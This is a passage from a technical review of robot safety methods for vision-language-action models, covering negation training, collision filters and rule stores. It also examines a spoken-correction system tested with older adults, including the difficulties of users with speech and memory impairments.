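Their training method, NegaAlign, needs no new demonstrations, because a robot told to place any food except the chips can use a skill it already has, such as placing the hamburger. The researchers match each negated instruction with the plain instructions that satisfy it and the one it excludes. They add small layers to the model and train them so that "any food except the chips" affects the model's representation of the picture much as "place the hamburger" does. A gate in each layer opens only for negated instructions, which keeps performance on plain ones almost unchanged. For π0.5, this training took 4.6 hours. Training on demonstrations of negated instructions took about 180 hours and gave the same success rate.

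On a real arm, π0.5 followed the exceptions in 12% of 250 trials before the training and 89% afterwards. In the cooking task, its score rose from 0 to 48 out of 50. This is the best evidence so far that a VLA can follow a "not". But Li and colleagues adapted the model to a given set of negated instructions, so the results don't show how it would handle a prohibition an owner makes up on the spot. About one trial in nine still failed, which is a high failure rate when the excluded object is dangerous, as in "give me a tool, except the knife".

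They also tried having a small VLM reword each instruction without the negation. This raised π0.5's success rate to only 56% on instructions with exceptions and lowered it to 72% on plain instructions. A larger VLM might do better.

Physical Intelligence's π0.7 follows unusual instructions more reliably than its predecessors. *π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot that had always put rubbish in the bin and dishes in a dish tub. When told to do the reverse, π0.7 did much better than π0.5 and π0.6. This suggests that the tendency to repeat the training task, which Fang and colleagues found, is weakening. But "put the dishes in the bin" still tells the robot to do something, so the result doesn't show whether π0.7 would obey a prohibition.

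### How AEGIS alters each movement

Srivastava and Aqlan conclude that a system built on such a model should enforce prohibitions outside the instruction. Other software then blocks movements that would break the rule, so the VLA doesn't have to process "not" correctly.

AEGIS, which Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025) describe in *VLSA*, does this for collisions. It works with an existing VLA and needs no retraining:

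1. A VLM receives the task instruction and a camera picture and names the one object most likely to be in the way, such as "Red milk carton".
2. A detector called GroundingDINO draws a box around that object in the picture.
3. Two depth cameras turn the box into a cloud of points in space. The software discards stray points and keeps the largest cluster.
4. It fits the smallest possible ellipsoid, a stretched sphere, around the points. Another ellipsoid encloses the robot's hand.
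5. At every step, the software changes the VLA's movement as little as possible while keeping the two ellipsoids apart.

The last step uses a control barrier function, *h*, which is positive in safe states and negative in unsafe ones. Here *h* is the gap between the two ellipsoids. The software looks for the command *u* closest to the VLA's command that satisfies the condition

rate of change of *h* ≥ −α(*h*)

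The function α sets how quickly the gap may shrink. Hu and colleagues chose α(*h*) = 10*h*, so the hand may approach quickly from far away but has to slow down as it gets closer. When the gap is zero, it can't shrink any further.

Suppose the hand moves straight towards the milk carton. In their simulation, the hand's speed is 0.2*u*, so the gap shrinks at that rate and the condition becomes

−0.2*u* ≥ −10*h*, which means *u* ≤ 50*h*

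With distances in metres and a VLA that keeps sending *u* = 1, or 20 centimetres per second, the filter does the following:

| Gap | Highest command allowed | Command carried out | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 cm | 5 | 1 | 20 cm/s |
| 2 cm | 1 | 1 | 20 cm/s |
| 1 cm | 0.5 | 0.5 | 10 cm/s |
| 2 mm | 0.1 | 0.1 | 2 cm/s |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

At 20 steps per second, the gap halves with every step once it is below 2 centimetres, so the hand keeps getting closer to the carton without touching it. Commands to move away always satisfy the condition, as do commands to move sideways along a flat surface. If the VLA commands the hand to move forwards at 1 and sideways at 0.5 when the gap is 1 centimetre, the filter halves the forward part and leaves the sideways part unchanged.

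The reachability filter for wheeled robots needed seconds to add a new zone because it computed every state from which escape was impossible. AEGIS checks only the current gap and how fast the next movement would close it, which takes about a third of a millisecond. This check is enough because the simulated hand can change speed instantly. For a heavy arm with a braking distance, *h* would also have to account for speed.

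Hu and colleagues prove that the hand can't hit the obstacle if it starts clear of it, the system has picked the right object to avoid, and the ellipsoids fully enclose that object and the hand. To test AEGIS, they added obstacles to 16 simulated tasks and ran 1,600 trials. π0.5 alone avoided collisions in 17% of them, and π0.5 with AEGIS did so in 69%. The share of completed tasks also rose, from 58% to 67%, because a robot that knocks things over often blocks its own way. But in the longest tasks, completion fell from 54% to 46%.

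Collisions still occurred in almost a third of the trials. Hu and colleagues attribute them mainly to the perception steps: the VLM named the wrong object, the detector located it incorrectly, or the clean-up removed points that belonged to the object. AEGIS also protects only the hand, so the elbow can still hit something.

### When the filter pushes the robot off course

Even when the filter works as intended, it may push the hand to a height that was rare in the VLA's training data. The VLA may then move erratically and fail to return to its task.

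Park, Hong and colleagues (2026) tried to fix this in *Route-Guided CBF-QP Repair for Safe Vision-Language-Action Models*. A VLA plans several movements at a time, so their software can check whether the planned path runs into the obstacle's ellipsoid. If it does, the software compares a detour to the left with one to the right and favours movements along the better one, while the barrier condition stays in force. In their tests, AEGIS completed the task without a collision in 151 of 320 runs. Adding detours raised that only to 159, and made results worse in one of the four groups of tasks. It may matter more that, even with the filter, fewer than half the runs were both safe and successful.

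The same difficulty arises in navigation. *A Safe Action Is Not Enough* (Nguyen, Zimmer and colleagues, 2026) points out that a movement can pass every safety check and still lead to a place from which the policy cannot finish safely. Their method sometimes replaces the policy's choice with another movement that seems to leave more options open. In six simulated settings, it reduced a measure of accumulated risk by 2% to 58%, with little effect on task success.

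Lyu, Sun and colleagues (2026) go further in *ForesightSafety-VLA*, arguing that a filter added afterwards can't make a VLA safe by itself. They built 66 simulated scenes with hazards such as hot pans and fragile objects, and even the best policy they tested sometimes finished its task in an unsafe way. Changes to the layout or the camera picture made the policies much less safe, while ordinary rewording of the instruction mattered less. The collisions that remained in the AEGIS tests support their argument, because the filter relies on the same kind of camera picture. Still, the filter raised the share of runs without a collision from 17% to 69%, a large improvement for software that doesn't change the VLA.

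### The Constraint Space, a store of written rules

A gap between two ellipsoids can't express every prohibition. An ellipsoid around the stove would keep the hand, and probably the bowl, away from it, but it would also stop the robot from putting a pan there. A rule about which objects may go where has to constrain the robot's plan rather than its movement.

Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *A Generalizable Approach to Safety-Aware Robotic Behavior Planning*, keep such rules as sentences in what they call a Constraint Space. Their benchmark has 93 rules for tabletop work in homes, kitchens, offices and laboratories. Most of them are irrelevant at any given moment, since a rule about liquids near electronics doesn't matter if there is no liquid on the table. The system therefore has to select the ones that apply:

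1. A VLM describes the camera picture in words.
2. A small network turns the task and the description into a dividing line between rules that apply and rules that don't.
3. A planner receives the selected rules with the task and the picture, and writes a plan from a fixed set of steps, such as Grasp(tape) and Put(tape, shelf).
4. Another VLM, the Safety Inspector, passes or fails the plan. If it fails the plan, it corrects the list of rules and the planner tries again.
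5. After three failures, the system calls a person for help.

In step 2, the network represents each rule by a list of numbers, *x*, and the situation by another list, *w*, and a single number, *b*. The rule applies if its distance from the dividing line is positive:

distance = (*w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *b*) ÷ length of *w*

The real lists have 512 numbers, but this example uses two. Suppose a laptop stands next to a full glass, and the network gives this situation *w* = (3, 4) and *b* = −5. A rule about liquids near electronics with *x* = (2, 1) gets (6 + 4 − 5) ÷ 5 = 1, so it applies. A rule about blades with *x* = (0, 1) gets (0 + 4 − 5) ÷ 5 = −0.2, so the system leaves it out. If someone replaces the glass with a knife, *w* and *b* change, and the rule about blades may apply instead of the one about liquids.

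Rule selection is the weak point. In 150 new situations, the network found only 37% of the safety rules that applied, and only 40% of the rules it selected were relevant. It got the whole list right in four situations. A search for rules similar in meaning to the task and scene did worse, finding 24% of the applicable rules.

The Safety Inspector has to compensate for this, and it did much better. It made the right decision on 90% to 98% of 390 test plans, depending on the VLM. These figures don't separate unsafe plans it approved from safe plans it rejected, although approving an unsafe plan is far worse.

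When the inspector proposes a new rule and another model approves it, the system adds the rule to the store. Wu and colleagues tested this learning on 50 scenes, in five batches of ten. People judged the final plan safe and complete in 3, 4, 2, 2 and 5 scenes respectively. The last batch was the best, but with only ten scenes per batch, this could easily be chance.

In two demonstrations on a real robot, a selected rule led the robot to clear an object out of the way first. It moved a pair of scissors when asked to put a roll of tape on a shelf, and it moved a bottle before picking up the ball beside it. Wu and colleagues say the system doesn't replace collision avoidance or motion control. The arm can still knock something over while carrying out a correct plan.

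### Who names the hazard, and what if it is the wrong one

In AEGIS, the person only gives the task, and the VLM selects what to protect. It names just one object, so if it picks the milk carton when the owner is worried about the candle, the candle gets no protection. The Constraint Space uses rules that were stored beforehand or that models added later. A person steps in when the inspector has rejected three plans in a row, but has no direct way to say "nothing goes on the stove today". Both systems usefully address hazards that nobody has mentioned, but neither enforces the owner's own prohibition.

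Kim, Kim and Lee's system for robot hands enforces prohibitions while it generates grasps. A language model splits "grasp the handle but do not touch the body" into what to grasp and what to avoid, and another model finds the forbidden part on a 3D scan of the object. As the grasping model develops several grasps in parallel, the software shifts them away from the forbidden part, drops the ones that are heading for it and copies the better ones. This reduced the violation rate from 57.9% to 17.2% without any training examples of negated instructions.

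A designer could fairly easily make the other two systems accept rules from the owner. AEGIS's detector could search for "the candle" if the owner named it, much as the system for wheeled robots searches for a rug. In the Constraint Space, the owner's rules could skip the selection step and always apply. Enforcing a ban on a whole task might not need a model, because a few lines of code can reject any plan that contains Put(bowl, stove). Nobody seems to have tested these combinations, and rejecting plans this way works only for robots that plan in named steps, which OpenVLA doesn't do.

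All of these systems depend on finding the right object. If AEGIS fits its ellipsoid around the wrong one, the arm avoids that object and otherwise follows the VLA's commands. If every remaining collision in its tests came from such mistakes, and such mistakes left the arm colliding as often as it does without AEGIS, then AEGIS would have protected the right object in about 62% of runs. The true share is probably higher, since some collisions involved parts of the arm that AEGIS doesn't protect. If the grasping system marks the wrong part of the mug as forbidden, it steers the fingers away from that part and may let them close on the body. In the Constraint Space, if the VLM misses the glass, the system may drop the rule about liquids, and the inspector may miss the glass too.

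As with spoken no-go zones, the owner would probably notice such a mistake in time only if the robot showed on a screen which object it had outlined as forbidden. An owner who saw the outline around the milk carton could point out the candle.

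## Older adults correcting an assistive robot with BRIDGE

An assistive robot wipes a person's forearm or brings a spoon to their mouth, so its mistakes directly affect that person, who may be the only one able to tell that something is wrong. BRIDGE, a system from Carnegie Mellon University and the Honda Research Institute, lets the person adjust the robot's movement by speaking, and the robot answers aloud. *Bidirectional Human-Robot Communication for Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of BRIDGE with 18 people aged 74 to 90, 16 of whom had no experience with autonomous robots.

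### From two buttons to speech

Obi, a commercial feeding robot with a spoon and four bowls, has two buttons, one to select a bowl and one to make the robot scoop. Neither changes the size of the mouthful or the speed of the spoon. *VoicePilot* (Padmanabha, Karachiwalla and colleagues, 2024) connected Obi to the language model GPT-3.5 Turbo, which turned spoken requests into short programs. Eleven older adults without disabilities tried it. Asked to make the robot feed them quickly, only six succeeded at the first attempt. Six had trouble changing the size of the scoop, mainly because the robot couldn't see how much food was left in the bowl.

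At an earlier demonstration, people couldn't tell whether the robot had heard them, because it took a few seconds to respond. Some repeated themselves or got frustrated. Padmanabha and colleagues then added sounds to show that the robot was listening, along with spoken commands to pause and stop. But the language model had to trigger the stop, apparently after the user had said the wake-up phrase "Hey Obi", which is hard to do when the spoon is approaching too fast.

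Like LILAC, the system in *ExTraCT* (2024) matches a correction to the closest phrase on its list, but it can alert the user when no phrase is close enough. Its worst mistakes reversed the meaning of the correction. For example, it interpreted "Stay further away from the pineapple" as a request to move closer, because the closest match was "Stay close to pineapple".

### How BRIDGE changes a planned movement

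BRIDGE starts from a path that the robot has already planned. The path is a list of points, each with a position, a speed and a force. The software labels each point with the nearest body landmark, such as the left wrist or the mouth, or with "none" if nothing is close. A correction then works like this:

1. A speech recogniser waits until the person has finished and sends the whole sentence to the robot, which pauses.
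2. The language model GPT-4.1 receives the sentence, the labelled points and the previous exchange.
3. It outputs a multiplier for each quantity that should change, and one short sentence for the robot to say.
4. The software applies the multipliers, and the robot continues along the new path.

"Go faster" multiplies the speed of the whole path by 2, and "go slower" by 1/2. Words like "slightly" or "much" change the multiplier, up to about 3 or down to about 1/3. If the person mentions a part of the body, the change fades with distance from it:

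factor = 1 + (*k* − 1) × exp(−*d*² ÷ 2σ²)

Here *k* is the multiplier, *d* is the distance from the landmark, and σ is 7 centimetres. If someone says "press harder around my wrist" and *k* is 2, the force doubles at the wrist, rises by 61% at 7 centimetres from it and by 14% at 14 centimetres.

BRIDGE changes the position of the robot's path by applying an imaginary pull towards a landmark or push away from it. The push acts only within 10 centimetres of the landmark, so "stay away from my elbow" has no effect on a part of the path that passes 12 centimetres from the elbow.

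The model uses the previous exchange to interpret remarks that are unclear on their own. After "go faster", it takes "a little bit more" as a further, smaller increase. It handles "undo that" by applying the inverse multiplier, so 1/2 cancels 2. This works well for speed and force, but the push and the pull follow different formulas, so undoing a change of position may not return the hand to exactly the same place. BRIDGE keeps only one previous exchange, so a second "undo that" would probably reverse the first one and bring back the unwanted change.

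Changes accumulate, so three requests to press harder multiply the force by 8. Wang and colleagues capped the speed of the hand at 10 centimetres per second but mention no similar cap on force, although the robot's own controller may impose one.

If a remark is unclear, the robot leaves the path alone and asks a question. In the published example, it responds to "This doesn't feel very good" with "Can you clarify what you'd like me to change?" The model's instructions also list "I'm sore" as an example of an irrelevant remark to ignore, but a person who says this while the robot is rubbing their arm is more likely to be complaining than making small talk. The model is allowed to halt the robot for good only if the person explicitly says "stop", so the response to "ow" or "enough" depends on how the model interprets it. It would be safer to halt at any sign of pain, since a false alarm wastes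 only a few seconds.

### What "not so hard" could mean

Suppose the robot is wiping someone's forearm at 8 centimetres per second, pressing with a force of 6 newtons (about the weight of 600 grams), and the person says "not so hard". The numbers are invented, but the replies are in BRIDGE's style.

| Reading | What changes | What the robot says | If the reading is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less force | 6 newtons becomes 3 | "I'm reducing the pressure by half" | The cloth still moves too fast |
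| Lower speed | 8 cm/s becomes 4 | "I'm moving at half the speed" | The cloth presses just as hard, for twice as long |
| More distance | The path shifts away from the elbow | "I'm moving away from your elbow" | The cloth presses just as hard somewhere else |

BRIDGE would probably interpret "too hard" as a request for less force. In an example from an earlier draft of Wang and colleagues' paper, it responds to "That was a bit too hard" by dividing the force by 1.5 and saying "I'm reducing the pressure slightly". During feeding, other readings become more plausible, because a spoon that bumps the lip may be moving too fast or going too far forward.

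The spoken confirmation would quickly reveal a wrong choice. If the speech recogniser missed the word "not", the person would also hear that the robot was about to press harder. But the robot doesn't wait for permission, so the person may feel the extra force before they can object. The language model writes the confirmation together with the multipliers, before the arm moves, so the confirmation describes only the intended change. The robot would say the same thing even if the arm then failed to reduce its force.

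A button labelled "Less pressure" always tells the robot to press less hard. However, the person has to work out that pressure is the problem, and the button won't help if the spoon is moving too fast. Covering everything BRIDGE can adjust would take 46 buttons, with 42 for the combinations of seven landmarks, three quantities and two directions, and four for the speed and force of the whole path. None of these buttons could express "slightly".

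The robot could also ask before changing anything. Wang and colleagues deliberately kept BRIDGE's questions open, so that users would decide for themselves what to adjust. Terashima, Yano and Tamukoh (2026), in *Adaptive Question Generation for Ambiguous Robot Instructions Based on Information Gain*, prefer questions that name the options, such as whether the person wants the red, orange or white book. Their software calculates how much uncertainty each possible question would remove:

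information gain = uncertainty before the question − average uncertainty after it

If the three readings of "not so hard" are equally likely, the uncertainty is log₂ 3, about 1.58 bits. Asking "Less pressure, slower, or further away?" removes all of it. Asking "Do you mean the pressure?" removes only 0.92 bits on average, because the answer is no two times out of three and the robot has to ask again. When several questions are equally informative, the software picks the one about the feature people find easiest to remember. The software identified the right object in 88.5% of cases, but the researchers tested only the first question, with people looking at pictures online.

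In *PARAssist* (Aliasghari and Nejat, 2026), the robot infers the most likely meaning from what the person has been doing and checks it with a yes-or-no question, such as "Do you want me to bring you a cup?" This suits a vague request for help better than a complaint about something that already hurts. If the person says "not so hard", the robot could lift the cloth off their arm before asking what they meant, since all three readings call for gentler contact.

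### Eighteen people and three tasks

The study used a Stretch 3, a wheeled robot with one arm, in an empty apartment in the participants' retirement community. Everyone did each task three times: with BRIDGE, with a version that made the same changes but never replied, and with a baseline that paused after each remark and then carried on unchanged. The order of the three conditions varied.

| Task | What participants had to change | Result with BRIDGE and the silent version |
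|---|---|---|
| Scratching the left arm | Position, from the wrist to a marked spot on the upper forearm | On average, the tool ended up close to the spot |
| Feeding applesauce | Speed, which started deliberately slow | The spoon moved three to four times as fast |
| Wiping the forearm with a dry cloth | Force, to suit themselves | No target, so only ratings |

These averages show that untrained people could move the robot in the direction they wanted. Wang and colleagues do not report how many trials succeeded or how often the model misinterpreted a remark.

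The spoken replies did not significantly improve the participants' ratings of their own success or their control over the robot. People could get the same result without the replies, at least in tasks where they could see or feel the change. With replies, they rated the robot as significantly more interactive, were more confident that it had understood them, and found it easier to tell what had changed. All 18 participants preferred the version that replied.

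Participants valued BRIDGE's clarifying questions more than its confirmations. BRIDGE asked a question after 17% of remarks, and all participants were positive about this. Opinions on the confirmations differed. One participant said the confirmations prepared them for what was coming, another said the robot didn't need to repeat what it was going to do, and a third expected the confirmations to become "annoying" over time. A designer could reasonably shorten the confirmations for regular users and keep the questions.

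The robot took 1.7 seconds on average to act after a person finished speaking, 1.3 for the language model and 0.4 for planning the new motion. This average covers both working versions, so it doesn't show how much time the replies added. It also excludes the time spent speaking, during which the robot keeps moving. At its top speed, it would travel 20 centimetres during a two-second sentence, which is most of the way from wrist to elbow. If the robot asks a clarifying question, and the question and answer take two seconds each, about seven seconds pass between the first remark and the change. The pause stops the hand from moving along the arm, but a cloth that is pressing too hard may keep pressing.

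Participants usually watched the robot first and made most of their corrections early. In the scratching and wiping tasks, they typically made over 80% of their corrections before the task was two-thirds done. A robot that touches people should therefore start gently, because users won't yet have corrected its first few movements.

### How people word a correction after a mistake

BRIDGE lets people speak freely, which they seem to prefer. In *Structured and Unstructured Speech2Action Frameworks for Human-Robot Collaboration*, 30 adults gave a robot spoken commands in two tasks, one with an exact script and one in conversational speech, and they preferred the conversational task. This doesn't show that the robot made fewer mistakes when they spoke freely.

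People's feedback also depends on how badly the robot has just behaved. In an online experiment for *On the Effect of Robot Errors on Human Teaching Dynamics*, Huang, Sheidlower and colleagues (2024) showed people six videos of a robot arm making a salad. It did well in two. In the other four, it missed a cup, poured from an empty one, spilled onions or added dishwasher pods. One group of 32 could rate the robot good or bad, or choose an instruction such as "move to left". Another group of 30 typed whatever they wanted.

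After an error, the first group mostly switched from ratings to instructions, took longer and picked out a shorter stretch of the video. The second group wrote more words. They also tended to write more when they considered the error more serious, but this link was weak. If the same happens with speech, corrections will take longest to say after the most serious errors. But people watching a recording have time to think, while someone with a spoon against their teeth may manage only one word.

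Many of the typed comments named the mistake without saying what to do about it, such as "Dishwasher pods do not belong in this salad". "I'm sore" also states a problem without giving an instruction, so a system that acts only on instructions will miss a common kind of correction. The fixed choices let people correct the robot's movements but not explain what it had misunderstood. People chose the simple "bad" rating more often for the dishwasher pods than for the other errors. One participant explained that the robot didn't understand a concept, and that a series of movements couldn't teach it.

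The group that typed freely found its interface significantly more expressive, but not significantly easier to use. Being able to say more doesn't always help. For example, QuickLAP's drivers asked for things their car couldn't represent.

### Who can use each channel

Neither the BRIDGE study nor VoicePilot tested the people who most need such robots. VoicePilot's participants could all feed themselves, and BRIDGE's lived independently. Disabilities affect the three channels in different ways:

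| | Button | Spoken fixed command | Speech in the person's own words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limited hand movement | Works only if it is within reach of a hand, foot or head | Leaves the hands free | Leaves the hands free |
| Impaired speech | Works | May work if the recogniser knows the voice | Longer sentences allow more errors |
| Impaired hearing | Works | Works, but the person misses spoken replies | The person misses confirmations and questions |
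| Memory problems | A label shows what it does | The person has to remember the word | No words to remember, but questions to follow |

Limited movement and impaired speech often occur together because conditions such as cerebral palsy and stroke can cause both. Dysarthria, a disorder of the muscles used for speaking, affects about 170 people in 100,000. In *Benchmarking Commercial Speech Recognition and Multimodal Large Language Models on Dysarthric Speech*, Alsayegh and Masood (2025) tested eight commercial systems on recordings of eight speakers. The best systems got 1% to 2% of words wrong for mild dysarthria, but every system got more than 51% wrong for severe dysarthria.

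Training speech recognition systems on impaired speech helps a good deal. In a 2025 competition that supplied over 400 hours of such speech, the winning system had a word error rate of 8.11% (Zheng, Phukon and colleagues, 2025, *The Interspeech 2025 Speech Accessibility Project Challenge*). This is an average, and the rate can be much higher for the most severely affected speakers.

Condado and Lobo (2026), in *DIY Customized Speech Recognition for a Person with Speech Disabilities*, adapted a speech recogniser to Condado's voice. He has cerebral palsy, and strangers have trouble understanding him. With a few hundred recordings and an ordinary home computer, he reduced its word error rate from 30% to 12%. If errors were independent, it would now get all three words of "not so hard" right about 68% of the time, up from 34%. That is a large improvement for conversation but still poor for a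 safety control. Typing is also slow for him because of his condition.

Condado and Lobo also note that their speech recogniser, Whisper, sometimes invents whole phrases, as Koenecke and colleagues found. This happens more often with people who have aphasia, a language disorder that can follow a stroke. In a robot like BRIDGE, an invented phrase could change the movement without any request from the user, though a spoken confirmation would at least reveal the error.

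The robot in *Assessing Physical Frailty and Fall-Risk Indicators with Social Robots* (2026) accepted only touch, because speech recognisers are often less accurate with older voices. *Industry case studies of adapting TTS for smooth interactions* (2026) notes that older people may also speak slowly, which leads to interruptions. BRIDGE acts once it detects the end of a sentence, so if somebody says "press", hesitates and then adds "less hard", it might respond to "press" alone. In the *Industry case studies* tests with 27 care-home residents, people differed widely in how fast they wanted the robot to talk. A robot that confirms its changes aloud should therefore let users set the speed, and should show the text on a screen for those who can't hear it.

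Memory problems make it harder for a robot to understand a person and for the person to respond to the robot. A review, *Conversational AI in Cognitive and Social Training for People with Dementia*, describes a trial in which five people with dementia enjoyed using a robot that often failed to understand them. *Conversational System as Assistant Tool in Reminiscence Therapy* reports another trial, with ten patients, in which those who were highly confused were very likely to ignore the robot's spoken help. Speech may still be the best sound for a robot to use, since *Enhancing prompt perception in dementia* found that a human voice prompted correct actions better than other sounds did.

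An open question such as "What would you like me to change?" requires the person to remember what was bothering them and put it into words. A question with two named options is probably easier, but the person still has to start the correction. In *Optimizing Technology-Based Prompts for Supporting People Living With Dementia*, carers generally doubted that people in the later stages of dementia would use a prompting device on their own. A robot for these people needs gentle default settings and a carer who can stop it.

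### Feeling in control and being safe

The most worrying result of the BRIDGE study was that participants gave the baseline high ratings for success in the wiping task, even though the robot never changed its force when asked. At least three-quarters of these ratings were 5 or higher out of 7, and they did not differ significantly from the ratings for BRIDGE. Some participants said they had felt the force change. In the scratching task, where participants could see that the tool stayed near the wrist, at least three-quarters of the baseline ratings were 2 or lower.

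Wang and colleagues attribute this to a known bias. People who give a command and wait for its effect tend to believe they caused whatever happens next. The pause after each remark probably strengthened the impression. Wang and colleagues conclude that users need to be told what the robots are doing. But the same bias means users might believe a false confirmation, so the robot should measure the force after the change and report the result instead of announcing what it intends to do.

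VoicePilot shows a similar gap between feeling and performance. Its participants gave a median rating of 7 out of 7 for feeling in control, although five of the 11 had failed to get a quick mouthful at the first attempt. Neither figure measures safety. The BRIDGE questionnaire didn't ask whether people felt safe, and their answers wouldn't have proved that they were. A safety test would record the highest force on the skin, the time between a complaint and a drop in that force, and how often a correction made things worse, none of which appear in the published results.

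Researchers testing feeding robots have relied on someone other than the user as the final safeguard. In *Active Robot-Assisted Feeding with a General-Purpose Mobile Manipulator* (2019), eight people whose impairments made it hard to feed themselves controlled a robot through a tablet. One man tested it at home with a head tracker. An experimenter with a stop button was present throughout. Someone who eats alone with such a robot would need a stop control they can work themselves, such as a switch beside the head.
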